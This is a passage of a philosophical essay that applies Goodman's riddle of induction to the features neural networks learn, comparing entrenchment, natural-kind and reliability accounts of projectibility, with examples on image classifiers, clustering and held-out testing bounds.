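Goodman's rules apply to hypotheses without exceptions. If a feature is right 87% of the time, counterexamples will almost immediately refute the hypothesis that every picture with the feature shows a bird. The weaker hypothesis that most pictures with the feature show birds survives. But two "most" hypotheses can support different predictions about a particular picture without contradicting each other, so Goodman's rule for when one hypothesis overrides another no longer applies. We would have to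 extend the rule to statistical hypotheses before we could use it to assess the features that classifiers use.

### Whose record counts

The definition of entrenchment does not refer to what stands out to human perception, and an engineer might want that kind of definition. But the record Goodman had in mind was a record of human predictions, and perception influenced those predictions, since people projected "green" partly because they could see green.

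One could also count machines' predictions. A classifier that sorts new photographs by a faint pattern uses checked cases to classify unchecked ones, which looks a lot like projection. The transfer of adversarial examples suggests that separately trained networks often share such features, and a classifier installed on a billion phones might use its features billions of times a day. If these uses count, a non-robust feature could, within weeks, have been projected more often than "bird".

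Goodman's insistence on explicit formulation makes this view hard to apply to neural networks. He has good reason to insist on it, because when two predicates agree on every case so far, the predictions alone don't reveal which one a predictor used. People's words show which predicate they used, but a network outputs only a label, so identifying its predicate requires looking inside the network or testing it on cases where the two predicates differ.

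Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, ran a test of the second sort, borrowed from research on how children learn words. They showed a network an unfamiliar object together with two others, one of the same shape and one of the same colour, and recorded which of the two its internal features placed closer. The network had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It chose the shape match 68% of the time on 50 sets of pictures from a psychology laboratory and 97% of the time on 30 sets from the web. But the preference varied greatly between networks that differed only in their random starting weights, although they classified photographs about equally well. So a billion correct labels from different networks are not a billion entries in the record of one predicate. (The test compared shape only with colour. It gives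 no information about faint pixel patterns.)

Even if we could identify a network's features perfectly, counting machine use would let a company make its classifier's features projectible just by installing the classifier everywhere. This odd result follows because Goodman counted projections whether or not they came true. Counting only successful projections would avoid it, but then a feature would be projectible because it is reliable, and its past use would only be evidence of that reliability.

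Inheritance is a more promising route for a new feature. The faint pattern might belong to a family of texture features that biologists already use to identify feathers, and so inherit some of that family's standing. But it might equally belong to the family of marks that camera lenses leave on pictures, which photographers also have a long record of generalising about. We have to know where the pattern comes from to know which family should count.

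### How a machine can learn an overhypothesis

Goodman didn't explain how anyone arrives at an overhypothesis. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, showed that a learner can do so by ordinary statistical inference. A Bayesian model starts with a probability for each possible state of affairs and revises these probabilities as data come in. A hierarchical Bayesian model does this at several levels of generality at once.

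For the marbles, the lowest level is the proportion of each colour in each bag. The level above has two quantities that describe the whole stack. One of them, β, gives the overall proportion of black marbles. The other, α, is small if each bag tends to be uniform and large if every bag has about the same mixture. After one black marble from a new bag, the probability that the next is also black is

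$$\frac{1+\alpha\beta}{1+\alpha}$$

for given values of α and β. With β at one half and α at 0.02, this comes to 0.99. With β at one quarter and α at 50, it is only about 0.26, because in a stack of mixed bags one marble tells you little about the rest.

The model infers likely values of α and β from earlier bags. After 20 marbles from each of 10 all-black and 10 all-white bags, it inferred that α was small. After one black marble from a new bag, it then estimated that 99% of that bag's marbles were black. Kemp and colleagues compared this with a version that kept α and β fixed, which estimated 75% whatever the earlier bags had contained.

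They also used the model to explain how children come to expect things with the same name to have the same shape. Linda Smith and colleagues had earlier spent eight weeks teaching 17-month-olds four invented names, each for two objects alike in shape but different in colour, texture and size. Choosing among three objects, the children then extended a new name to the one with the matching shape 70% of the time, and 65% in a repeat of the experiment. Given the same eight objects, the model also favoured shape. It also predicted that, with 64 marbles to examine, the best way to learn whether bags are uniform is to take two from each of 32 bags. Taking one from each of 64 bags reveals nothing about uniformity.

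An extended version sorted categories into broader kinds on its own. Given two examples from each of four categories, it learned to generalise by shape for solid objects and by material for substances that don't hold a shape.

This is an advance for Goodman's purposes, since the learner gets its preference from data and doesn't need a ready-made tradition, but it doesn't solve the riddle. Kemp and colleagues specified in advance which aspects of an object were its colour, shape and texture, and assumed that the model would recognise a new shape as a shape. If they had described the marbles as grue and bleen, bags examined entirely before *t* would be just as uniform under that description. If someone then drew a green marble from a new bag shortly before *t*, the model would predict that the marbles left in that bag until after *t* would be grue, and therefore blue.

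The model also needs a starting assumption about α itself, here a weak expectation that bags are uniform. Kemp and colleagues suggest adding further levels until the assumption at the top is simple or general enough to be innate. This reduces how much a learner must assume at the start, but the learner must always assume something.

### Language models inherit human predicates

An image classifier learns from pixels and a short list of labels, whereas a language model, a network trained to predict the next word of a text, learns from an enormous body of human writing. That writing contains many generalisations about green things and very few about grue things, so a language model's training data includes something close to the record of past use that Goodman describes.

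Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, tested whether such a record shapes the generalisations a model makes. They invented eight entities with names such as "ruper" and arranged them in a tree. Entities on neighbouring branches shared six invented properties, more distant ones shared four, and those on opposite sides of the tree shared two. They never stated the categories. They mixed sentences such as "bisder gruffles deakly" into the ordinary training text of Pythia and OLMo 2, two families of openly available language models, so that these sentences made up about 2–4% of the text.

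One entity also had a new property that the training text never mentioned for its nearest neighbour. After training, the models assigned the neighbour a higher probability of having this property than of having properties of entities from other categories. This difference disappeared when the team removed the shared properties from the training text. In OLMo 2 with one billion weights, the team could also recover the invented tree from the model's internal activity, which had become more similar for entities in the same category.

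When the team regrouped the same entities and continued training, the models learned the new grouping less well than models never trained on the old one. This fits Goodman's (1984) description of entrenchment as resulting from "inertia modified by invention".

But the inertia was weak, and the models lost both the facts and the grouping within a few hundred training steps after the invented sentences stopped. A few examples in the prompt could also make a model generalise by a different grouping from the one it had learned. Unlike Goodman's record of past use, which is a historical fact that nobody can erase, a network's preference lasts only while something keeps it in the weights.

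Larger models, up to seven billion weights, generalised along the tree less strongly than smaller ones given the same data. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that large models memorise each fact quickly and so rely less on categories. But the researchers kept the amount of invented text fixed, whereas developers normally increase data along with size, so the trend may not hold for the much larger models now in use.

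Human writing also contains conventions about how far a generalisation reaches. In a study of four-year-olds and adults, the psychologist Susan Gelman and colleagues found that people are most willing to extend a new property to a particular bear after hearing that "all bears" have it, less willing after "bears", and least willing after "some bears". In *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026) repeated the study with models that take both pictures and text. Only two of the ten models, both from the Qwen3-VL family, could reliably recognise the animals and objects and use "all" and "some" correctly. Those two showed the same order of willingness as people. In their middle layers, the representation of "every bear" was also close to that of "all bears", and "a bear" was close to "bears", so the models were not just reacting to particular words.

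Both experiments support the descriptive half of Goodman's theory, that past use steers future generalisation. They give less support to his claim that past use makes a generalisation legitimate. Sobotka and colleagues assigned the invented names to the tree at random, with a new vocabulary for each run, and the models generalised along whatever categories they were given, although nothing in the world made it true or false that a ruper had the new property.

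### Could the record be an accident?

The main objection to Goodman's theory is that people might have entrenched grue if history had gone differently, and it seems strange that grue would then have been the right predicate to use. As early as 1965, the philosopher Howard Kahane argued in *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* that entrenchment was as inadequate as the solutions Goodman had rejected.

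Goodman replied that nothing beyond the record of past use makes a predicate right to project. He wrote in his 1984 essay that right categorisation "derives from rather than underlies entrenchment", and added that why some categories became entrenched and others didn't "does not matter here". On this view, we can't ask whether history luckily picked out the right predicates, because they are right only because history picked them out. He also pointed out that a valid induction may have a false conclusion. If emeralds dug up after *t* turned out to be blue, people who had predicted green would have been wrong but would have reasoned correctly.

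The theory is less conservative than it sounds. Entrenchment only decides between hypotheses that fit all the evidence so far. A single whale with lungs refutes "All sea creatures with fins breathe through gills", however long people have relied on it. Entrenchment also gives no reason to reject a new predicate that conflicts with nothing familiar, so scientists can introduce new terms and networks can learn new features.

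Still, the reply works only for someone who wants to know which inductions count as valid by our standards. An engineer deciding whether to trust a faint pattern in X-ray images wants to know whether it will still appear in next year's patients. A long record of use may be good evidence that it will, but only if what people have found worth projecting is connected to how the world is arranged. Goodman declined to look for such a connection, but the American philosopher W. V. Quine proposed that natural selection had created one by favouring creatures whose sense of similarity fitted the world.

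## The view that projectible features track natural kinds

A natural kind is a grouping that reflects the structure of the world and not only human interests. The chemical elements are the usual example. If emeralds form such a kind and grue things don't, this would explain why people should expect the next emerald to be green, whatever words they have used in the past. Quine, Richard Boyd and David Lewis developed this idea in different ways and disagree about how large a role human perception plays in it.

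### Quine's innate sense of similarity

In *Natural Kinds*, Quine (1969) defined a projectible predicate as one that is true of all and only the things of some kind. He also applied this definition to a puzzle from the philosopher Carl Hempel. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "All non-black things are non-ravens". A green leaf is an instance of the second statement, so it seems to be evidence about ravens, which is absurd. Quine answered that ravens are a kind and non-ravens are not, so the leaf supports neither statement. Grue things are not a kind either, because they resemble one another less than green things do.

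The view then depends on similarity, and Quine thought that people are born with a standard for judging it. An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. Without some ranking of similarity, it couldn't learn anything, because every new experience would be equally similar to all the earlier ones. In a neural network, the inductive bias supplies this ranking.

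Quine argued that creatures which generalise badly tend to die before they reproduce, so the survivors have inherited a sense of similarity that mostly works.

But Quine didn't think the innate standard was the best one. In a passage quoted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he described how people move from an "animal sense of similarity" towards one "determined by scientific hypotheses". A marsupial mouse, for example, looks more like an ordinary mouse than like a kangaroo, but zoologists group it with the kangaroo. Even green matters less by the scientific standard, since Quine wrote that colour is "king in our innate quality space, but undistinguished in cosmic circles". He expected a mature science to stop using a general notion of similarity altogether. A chemist who knows which atoms two molecules contain, and how they are arranged, doesn't need to ask how alike the molecules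 are.

Quine's theory therefore needs human salience at the beginning but not at the end. A pixel pattern that nobody can see fails his innate standard, and might pass the scientific one. (Buckner drew on Quine when he took up the riddle for adversarial examples.)

### Boyd's property clusters

*Millikan's Historical Kinds* quotes a 1948 passage in which Bertrand Russell observed that dogs bark, growl and wag their tails, while cats mew, purr and lick themselves. Nothing in logic connects barking with tail-wagging, but people notice that the traits occur together and base their expectations on that.

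The American philosopher Richard Boyd explained why the properties of a natural kind occur together. He called such a kind a homeostatic property cluster, after homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps its temperature and chemistry steady. The properties in a cluster regularly occur together because something causal keeps them together. Some of the properties may help to produce the others, or one underlying mechanism may maintain them all. In dogs, the mechanism includes common descent, interbreeding and a shared course of development. No single property is essential, so a dog that never barks is still a dog. According to *William Whewell, Cluster Theorist of Kinds* (2023), philosophers usually date cluster theories to the late twentieth century, when many had given up looking for the essences of species, but Whewell had formulated such a theory over a century earlier.

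Boyd's theory handles emeralds better than Quine's definition does. Emeralds are a much better candidate for a kind than green things, which include frogs, traffic lights and lettuce. Their crystal structure, with its traces of chromium, makes emeralds green, and stones that nobody has dug up yet have the same structure. The date a miner finds a stone plays no part in that mechanism. On this view, a generalisation depends on whether a mechanism connects the property with the kind.

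None of this requires anyone to be able to see the properties in the cluster. Boyd did give human interests a role, because he thought a good classification has to suit both the causal structure of the world and the work of a particular discipline. Brigandt, in *How to Philosophically Tackle Kinds without Talking About 'Natural Kinds'*, goes further and argues that we should always study a kind together with the human aims behind it, including ethical and environmental ones. But an interest in dogs is different from an ability to see what dogs have in common, since someone who wants to detect dogs can use an invisible trait to do it.

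### Lewis's natural properties

The American philosopher David Lewis held that a few properties, likely including mass and electric charge, are perfectly natural. All other properties are less natural, and the longer a property's definition in terms of the perfectly natural ones, the less natural it is. Colours are not perfectly natural, but they are more natural than grue.

Lewis's definitions have to start from the fundamental properties, not from the words a speaker grew up with. This answers the argument that green and grue are symmetrical because each can be used to define the other. A definition of green in terms of fundamental properties would be long, but a definition of grue would have to include the definitions of both green and blue, plus a clause about who examined what and when.

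Lewis's theory depends least on human salience, but it does not itself give us a way to recognise a natural property. Hatef (2024), in *Projectibility and Science*, points out that we can study records of language and facts about cognition, but we have no immediate access to the structure of the world. Lewis left the discovery of natural properties to physics. This is little help with a feature in a neural network, because physicists have no list of natural properties that would settle whether one pattern of pixels is better than another.

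The scale could also mislead, because a property can be fairly natural and still have no lasting connection with the label. For example, the JPEG format compresses a picture in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, and strong compression leaves faint steps in brightness at the block edges. "A step at every eighth pixel" is much easier to define than "the texture of dog fur", though it has nothing to do with dogs.

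### Two features that predict "dog"

Boyd's theory gives the clearest test for a learned feature. Suppose engineers train a network to recognize dogs, and most of their dog pictures come from owners' phones, which compress the files heavily. The other pictures come from professional collections with light compression. The network learns a *fur* feature, which responds to a fine texture that dogs' coats leave in the pixels, and a *compression* feature, which responds to the faint edges of the blocks that compression creates. The texture and the edges are too faint for people to see, and each feature gives the right answer for 90% of the pictures, including the held-out ones.

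They would behave differently elsewhere:

| New picture | Fur feature | Compression feature |
|---|---|---|
| Dog, heavily compressed phone picture | dog | dog |
| Dog, camera that doesn't compress | dog | no dog |
| Cat, heavily compressed phone picture | no dog | dog |
| Hairless dog, heavily compressed phone picture | no dog | dog |
| Chair, uncompressed, with faint fur texture added | dog | no dog |

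Inheritance and development cause a dog's fur to occur together with its teeth, bark and other traits. The same mechanism will be at work in any new dogs the engineers photograph in another country. No such mechanism in dogs causes their photographs to be compressed. The engineers should therefore trust the fur feature more than the compression feature, even though they can't see either one and both had the same score.

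The fur feature still makes mistakes. It misses hairless dogs, as we should expect when no property in the cluster is essential. An attacker can also fool it by adding fur texture to a picture of a chair, because the biology that gives dogs fur doesn't limit how people can edit images. So a feature can track a natural kind and still be non-robust.

The compression feature also has a mechanism behind it, but this one lies in phones and their owners' habits. The feature tracks heavily compressed files very well, and those arguably form a kind of their own. It also has a causal link with dogs, since people photograph their pets. If phones and habits stayed the same, the feature would keep working for thirty years. Boyd's test therefore doesn't sort features neatly into good and bad, but it does give the engineers an idea of which changes would break each one. A change in the coat would break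 the fur feature, and a new file format would break the compression feature.

Researchers could find out whether a network uses a fur feature or a compression feature to tell dogs from cats, even if they could see neither fur nor compression artifacts. They would photograph the same dogs and cats with several cameras and save the pictures in several formats. A feature that responds to dogs whatever the camera or format is a fur feature, or something like it, while one that responds to a particular format whatever the animal is a compression feature.

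The fixed-label experiment of Ilyas and colleagues doesn't settle whether the features in real networks are more like fur or more like compression, since either kind of feature could have produced the result. The CIFAR-10.1 test set doesn't settle it either, because its images come from the same large pool of web images as CIFAR-10's.

### Can an algorithm find kinds by itself?

The computer scientist John McCarthy wrote in *Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (1987) that AI has to solve some philosophical problems and evade others, and that the problem of natural kinds seemed to be one to evade. Much of machine learning has evaded it by letting programs form their own groups. In unsupervised learning, a program looks for structure in unlabelled data. Clustering, a common form, divides the data into groups of similar cases.

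One widely used method, *k*-means, needs the user to choose the number of groups, *k*. It places *k* centres among the data points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the groups stop changing. In this way it tries to make

$$\sum_{i} \lVert x_i - c(x_i)\rVert^2$$

as small as possible, where $c(x_i)$ is the centre of the group that contains the point $x_i$.

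In 2023 the philosopher David Watson claimed that people learn to identify natural kinds using clustering algorithms or something very similar. He thought that the right number of groups depends on the question. For example, pictures of two cat breeds and two dog breeds might fall into two groups by species or four by breed. He rejected the stronger thesis that natural kinds are whatever clustering would find under ideal conditions, because some kinds might be impossible to compute.

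Tom Sterkenburg objected that the user makes the important choice before the algorithm starts, by deciding how to measure the distance between cases. For example, a user might have four pictures: a dog and a cat, each with heavy and with light compression. If the user's measure sets the difference between the animals at 3 units and the difference in compression at 1 unit, dividing the pictures by animal gives a sum of 1 in the formula above and dividing them by compression gives 9, so *k*-means should separate dogs from cats. If the user swaps the two scales, the same method separates heavily compressed files from lightly compressed ones. A user who built the date *t* into the distance measure could get grue things as a group.

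Sterkenburg also objected that clustering has no clear standard of success. He appealed to Jon Kleinberg's proof that no clustering method can meet three reasonable demands. First, multiplying all the distances between points by the same number shouldn't change the groups. Second, any grouping should be possible, given suitable distances. Third, the groups should stay the same if their members move closer together and the groups move further apart.

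Mollema (2024) reports in *Responding to the Watson-Sterkenburg debate on clustering algorithms and natural kinds* that Watson, in his reply, agreed that many clustering algorithms produce far-fetched groups. But Watson argued that the choice of distance is part of the algorithm, since very little would be left of any algorithm without it. He also offered two standards of success: clusters should reappear when the data change slightly, and they should hold for new cases. In restating his claim, he said that clustering, or something like it, is essential to any effort to identify natural kinds. *Does clustering identify natural kinds?*, a comment from the German computing centre HLRS, jokingly expresses hope that the author's own algorithms are among those that succeed. Even if some algorithms find some kinds, a user can't infer from this that hers has.

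Mollema criticizes both. He thinks Sterkenburg is too severe, because which groupings are natural kinds is an empirical question, and an imperfect algorithm can still help scientists get closer to them. But he thinks Watson should claim only that clustering finds *kinds*, without calling them natural. People didn't come to use the word "water" by grouping samples of H₂O, and they apply it to many liquids that contain much besides H₂O. Clusters of this sort may reflect real patterns in experience without matching divisions in nature.

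Mollema's restriction seems right for learned features. The compression cluster would pass both of Watson's tests because it would reappear in every new sample from the same source. Someone would have to look at how people made the pictures to find out that the cluster is unrelated to the biology of dogs.

A neural network's latent space is a compressed representation of data in which similar cases lie close together. In *Kindhood and Latent Space* (2025), Chen sees a parallel between how points cluster in this space and how people sort objects into kinds. Chen concludes that a kind can't be reduced to a cluster of closely related properties, and that an account of what exists should include kinds from the start.

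A latent space partly avoids Sterkenburg's first objection, because the network learns the distances rather than the user setting them. But it learns them from particular data and for a particular training goal. A network trained on the dog pictures above might well place a heavily compressed picture of a cat near the dogs. Clusters that do match human categories may do so only because people chose the pictures and wrote the labels. Chen's parallel is evidence that networks and people sort in similar ways, which is weaker than evidence that either sorts by natural kinds.

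### The charge of circularity

People usually recognise kinds by the inductions they support. Biologists treat dogs as a kind largely because what they learn from some dogs holds for others. Saying that these inductions work because dogs are a kind then explains nothing. Some philosophers accept this and define kinds as the groupings that support induction.

Boyd's version has a partial answer, because we can investigate a mechanism separately. A breeder can trace a type of coat through several generations, and a biologist can watch hair follicles form in an embryo. These investigations could have shown that nothing in dogs connects the coat with the other traits. But they also rely on induction, using predicates such as "gene" and "cell", so the reasoning is still circular, although the circle is much wider.

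The same difficulty affects anyone who leaves the choice of predicates to science. Scientists can't make inductions without projectible predicates, so they seem unable to supply these predicates in the first place. Hatef considers a reply from the philosopher Hilary Kornblith, who argued that a small sample is enough when a population is uniform, like the marbles in Goodman's bags. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff, for example, drew conclusions about the composition of all DNA from only nine types of organism. But as Hatef says, this rule is safe only for someone who already knows that the samples belong to a natural kind.

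Hatef's defence is that philosophical arguments for scientific realism, the view that successful theories describe a world independent of us, show that the kinds are real. Scientific method was never supposed to show this. Scientists create concepts such as "quark", and their interests affect which concepts they create, but quarks, unlike money, would still exist without them. Hatef adds that some theoretical kinds, including atoms and genes, later became observable with better instruments.

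The best-known argument for realism is that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't roughly true. Hatef admits that this argument must not depend on induction, or it will be circular again. Goodman's riddle raises a further problem, because we could rewrite all of physics in grue-like terms so that it made exactly the same predictions for everything before *t*. That physics would have been just as successful so far, so success alone can't show that the ordinary kinds are the real ones. The realist has to say that ordinary physics explains the success better, and that judgement already depends on preferring some predicates to others.

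The circularity matters less to an engineer. She already trusts physics and biology, and wants to know whether a new feature is connected with things they describe. She needn't first settle what a natural kind is. Slater (2015), in *Natural Kindness*, questions whether a realist must do so before judging the categories of science. Her background in physics and biology gives her good reason to prefer the fur feature to the compression feature, though it doesn't give her an argument that would persuade somebody whose whole science was grue-like.

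Franklin-Hall (2015), in *Natural Kinds as Categorical Bottlenecks*, tries to avoid the realist's difficulties by defining natural kinds as categories that serve our own purposes and also those of a wide range of agents unlike us. This definition makes kinds fairly, though not completely, objective and gives no special role to what humans notice. It leaves open which other agents to count, and if some of them reasoned in grue-like terms, she would need a reason to ignore them.

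### What natural selection can show

Quine's evolutionary argument is weaker than it may seem. Hatef objects that natural selection favors beliefs that help an animal survive, which need not be true. Another problem is that our sense of similarity developed for medium-sized objects, while the best candidates for natural kinds, such as the elements, depend on structures far too small to see.

The argument also gives no reason to reject groupings that our ancestors never used. Many flowers have ultraviolet markings that people can't see but that guide bees to nectar. A bee that relies on such a marking is making a good generalisation. Our own sense of similarity worked for us, but that is no reason to expect a bee's or a network's to fail.

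Natural selection also could not have favoured green over grue if the date when grue switches colour is still in the future. An animal that expected leaves to switch colour in 1000 BC might have starved when they didn't, but one that expects the switch in 2035 has so far done as well as the rest of us.

Hatef accepts that our intuitive sense of similarity is unreliable and uses this to defend the appeal to science. Psychologists have found that people would rather say that an ellipse is like a circle than that a circle is like an ellipse, although similarity should work the same in both directions. When people identify letters, they may confuse C with O more often than they recognise W as W. Practical concerns also affect how people classify. In one study, landscape workers sorted trees into groups such as street trees and weed trees, while taxonomists sorted them largely by form.

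Science has moved away from such groupings. Early chemists focused heavily on the colours of the elements, but the periodic table now orders them by atomic number, which nobody can perceive. Physicists define mass and force through laws, not by pointing at examples that look alike. Hatef concludes that scientific kinds are more likely than intuitive ones to match the divisions in nature.

This history makes it hard to reject a feature just because people can't see it, since they couldn't see atomic number either. But scientists accepted atomic number because it helped explain how elements react, and a pattern that a network has found in some photographs hasn't yet explained anything. Someone would first have to trace the pattern to its source in the animals or the cameras, which Ilyas and colleagues didn't attempt for the features in their experiments.

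## The view that reliable prediction is enough

Tracing a pattern of pixels back to feathers or lenses takes work, and sometimes nobody knows how to do it. Some philosophers think a grouping can be a legitimate basis for induction without such an account, as long as it supports correct predictions about new cases. On this view, nobody has to be able to explain its success or see what the cases have in common. Engineers follow much the same principle when they choose between networks by their accuracy on held-out data.

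### Natural kinds without mechanisms

In *Kinds, Projectibility and Explanation* (2005), Häggqvist gave the name "bare projectibilism" to a theory of natural kinds that makes no appeal to explanation. Valero developed the theory further in *Bare Projectibilism and Natural Kinds* (2023), where a kind's degree of naturalness is the same thing as its degree of projectibility.

His main argument is that stricter theories keep excluding categories that scientists rightly use. Critics doubt, for example, that chemical elements or fundamental particles have the mechanism that Boyd's theory requires. Matthew Slater dropped the mechanism and required only that the properties reliably occur together, like three friends who usually go to the mall as a group. But the philosopher Manolo Martínez pointed out that some scientific categories don't fit this either. Suppose the three friends are instead in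 a tense love triangle. Seeing one of them at the mall is no evidence about the other two, but seeing two together is good evidence that the third isn't there. Martínez thinks that some categories in genetics work this way, because one gene can change the effect of another. The features that neural networks learn can also work this way, since a combination of pixels may predict a label when none of the pixels does so alone.

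One objection is that nearly everything is projectible to some degree. Even "things heavier than my head" supports a few predictions. Valero accepts this and concludes that naturalness comes in degrees, with "discovered on a Tuesday" near the bottom and "water" near the top. He measures a kind's naturalness by the variety of generalisations it supports, meaning how many there are, and by their robustness, meaning how few exceptions they have and how wide a range of circumstances they hold in. Electrons may support only a few generalisations, but those hold without exception. The old category "fish", which included whales and starfish, had some value because it let people predict that an animal lived in water, but the newer category of cold-blooded vertebrates with gills is more natural because it supports more predictions.

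The philosopher Quayshawn Spencer offered element 117, tennessine, as a counterexample. At the time, chemists had made only six atoms of it, each of which lasted less than a second, so they could hardly generalise from samples. Valero replied that projectibility depends on which generalisations hold, not on how easily people can discover them. For example, chemists' models predict that tennessine melts between 350 and 550 °C, and this would apply to every sample. He also denies that projectibility depends on anyone drawing the inference. His standard therefore doesn't depend on what people find salient, and a pattern that no person can see could meet it.

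It also gives a sensible result for the two features that predicted "dog". The fur feature is more projectible than the compression feature because it keeps working across cameras and file formats, and because an animal with dog fur probably also has a dog's teeth and bark. This conclusion doesn't require a description of the biology, but it does require knowing how the features behave under those different conditions. Their equal scores on held-out pictures don't show this, because Valero's projectibility depends on all the cases and a test score covers only some of them.

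### Projecting an arbitrary set

Thorn and Schurz (2024), in *Induction With and Without Natural Properties*, studied when such a measurement is reliable and set two conditions. The first is random sampling, in which every possible sample of a given size is equally likely. The second, which they call domain stability, is that choosing a different sample would not have changed the objects' intrinsic properties, meaning those that depend only on an object and its parts.

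Under these conditions, the proportion of green things in a sample is a good guide to the proportion in the whole collection. Thorn and Schurz simulated samples of 100 objects from a collection of 10,000, a million times for each possible proportion. The average error was greatest, at just under 4 percentage points, when half the objects were green.

They then tested a version of grue that is true of green things in the sample and of non-green things outside it. Suppose all 10,000 objects are green. Then all 100 objects in the sample have this property, and no others do. Predicting from the sample would put the share of objects with the property at 100%, but the true share is 1%. The prediction fails because the sampling determines which objects have the property.

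This argument does not require the members of a group to resemble one another. If somebody picked 4,000 of the 10,000 objects by lottery, about 40% of a random sample would belong to that group, even if it mixed emeralds with teaspoons. Thorn and Schurz therefore allow people to project highly gerrymandered properties, but people can project only the proportion of objects that have such a property. Learning that a teaspoon belongs to the lottery group gives no information about its other properties.

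An engineer tests a classifier to find out what proportion of photographs it labels correctly. If she draws a random sample of photographs and the classifier gets 93% of them right, it will probably get about 93% of the rest right too, even if the photographs it labels correctly have nothing else in common.

A speaker who grew up with "grue" might object that grue is the intrinsic property and green the one that depends on sampling. Thorn and Schurz reply that whether a property is intrinsic doesn't vary from speaker to speaker, so one side is mistaken. They rely on common sense and physics to decide which, and they say they are not trying to answer a sceptic about induction. Like Lewis's theory, this makes legitimacy independent of what an observer notices. In their example, Tamara can examine emeralds only through a sensor that detects grue. She finds that all her emeralds are grue, then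 learns the date and works out that they are green. She should still expect the next emerald to be green, although she detected grue first.

Another kind of bad predicate passes Thorn and Schurz's two conditions. Suppose every object has a unique weight, and someone weighs the sampled objects and then defines a property as "has one of these exact weights, or is blue". Every sampled object has the property, and it is intrinsic, yet projecting it to other objects would imply that they are all blue. Thorn and Schurz block this with an extra rule. Roughly, it forbids projecting a property when we know that the sampled objects have it only because of some other fact about them, and that this fact is much rarer outside the sample. A network that has memorised its training photographs has learned a similar predicate, with exact pixel values in place of weights.

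Thorn and Schurz consider a device that outputs 0 or 1 for each whole number from 0 to 1,000,000. Someone checks 1,000 numbers at random and finds that every output fits a certain function. Thorn and Schurz conclude that, under the rule, he may not project even that function if he has no background expectations about which functions are likely, because another function fits the same 1,000 outputs and disagrees with it on every other number. That seems right if he chose the function after seeing the outputs, but too strict if he wrote it down beforehand, because a false guess would have been very unlikely to pass 1,000 random checks.

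Thorn and Schurz do find some advantage for natural categories. They simulated a million objects scattered around eight centres in a four-dimensional space, then compared eight equal slices of that space with eight clusters that *k*-means found in the sample. They used 100,000 simulated collections for each of six sample sizes. The proportions for the clusters were slightly more accurate in small samples, but this advantage faded as the samples grew. Thorn and Schurz suggest that even a small gain could help creatures that often have to generalise from a few cases, which makes Quine's evolutionary argument measurable. But the clusters were natural only relative to the four dimensions the simulation started with.

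### What a held-out test guarantees

The mathematics gives this view its strongest support. Suppose an engineer fixes a feature, along with the cut-off that turns it into a yes or no, and then tests it on *n* new cases drawn independently from one source. Let *a* be its true accuracy on that source and $\hat a$ the accuracy she measures. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, gives

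$$P\big(|\hat a - a| \ge \epsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}.$$

With 10,000 cases and a margin ε of 0.02, the exponent is −2 × 10,000 × 0.0004 = −8, and $2e^{-8}$ is about 0.0007. The measured accuracy is therefore within 2 percentage points of the true accuracy with probability at least 99.9%. If the feature scores 93%, the engineer has good reason to think its true accuracy lies between 91% and 95%.

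The result doesn't depend on what the feature responds to, so it is the same for a bird's outline and a faint ripple in the pixels. It also doesn't depend on whether anyone has used the feature before or how many numbers describe each picture. Someone who rejects the ripple because it looks absurd is ignoring better evidence than people have for many familiar generalisations.

Fixing the feature in advance is essential. Suppose the engineer instead generates a million features with random outputs and tests them all on the same 100 photographs. Each has a true accuracy of 50%, but the best will probably classify about 74 photographs correctly. A larger test set greatly reduces this inflation, and with 10,000 photographs the best feature will score only about 52.4%.

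To allow for a search over *m* features, we can add up their chances of giving a misleading score. The chance that at least one score is off by ε or more is at most $2m\,e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$. For 10,000 test cases and a probability of 99.9%, the margin that covers every feature in the search grows as follows:

| Features tried on the same test set | Margin for every score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.019 |
| 1,000 | 0.027 |
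| 1,000,000 | 0.033 |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 0.042 |
| 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰, one for every way of labelling the test set | 0.59 |

Searching over a million features widens the margin of error surprisingly little. But if the engineer considers every possible labelling, one of them fits the test set perfectly, and the margin is too wide for her to learn anything from the result. She can avoid this by searching with one set of photographs and testing the best candidate once on another.

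### From testing features to learning them

Statistical learning theory extends this reasoning from testing a rule to learning one. Leslie Valiant's version aims to be "probably approximately correct", like the Hoeffding result, which has a 99.9% probability of being correct to within 0.02. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory*, the philosopher Gilbert Harman introduced this idea of success to other philosophers. In their 2007 book *Reliable Reasoning*, Harman and the engineer Sanjeev Kulkarni apply the theory to the problem of induction.

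Harman and Kulkarni argue, in a journal symposium on their book (Harman, Kulkarni and colleagues 2009, *Special Issue III*), that justifying an inductive method means assessing how likely its conclusions are to be correct. Their simplest method chooses, from a fixed set of rules, the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the data. This works only if the set is limited, because a set containing every possible rule brings back Goodman's problem.

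The rules have to be limited in their VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, and not simply in their number. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points that the rules can shatter. Rules shatter a set of points if, for every way of labelling the points yes or no, at least one rule produces that labelling. Straight lines in a plane can shatter three points at the corners of a triangle, but they can't shatter any set of four points. If the four points are the corners of a square, for example, no line can put one pair of opposite corners on one side and the other pair on the other. The VC dimension of straight lines in a plane is therefore three, although there are infinitely many lines.

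Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that if a set of rules has a finite VC dimension, one can calculate how many examples are enough for the chosen rule to be, with high probability, nearly as accurate as the best rule in the set. The same number is enough for any source of data. If the VC dimension is infinite, no such number exists.

Harman and Kulkarni connect this with Goodman, according to Kelly and Mayo-Wilson's (2008) review of their book, *Reliable Reasoning*. On their account, projectibility is part of the learner's inductive bias, either as a limit on which rules the learner considers or as a preference among them. The theorem doesn't determine which limited set of rules to start with, though. A set that contains only grue-like rules can also have a finite VC dimension, and a learner restricted to that set will reliably find the best rule in it.

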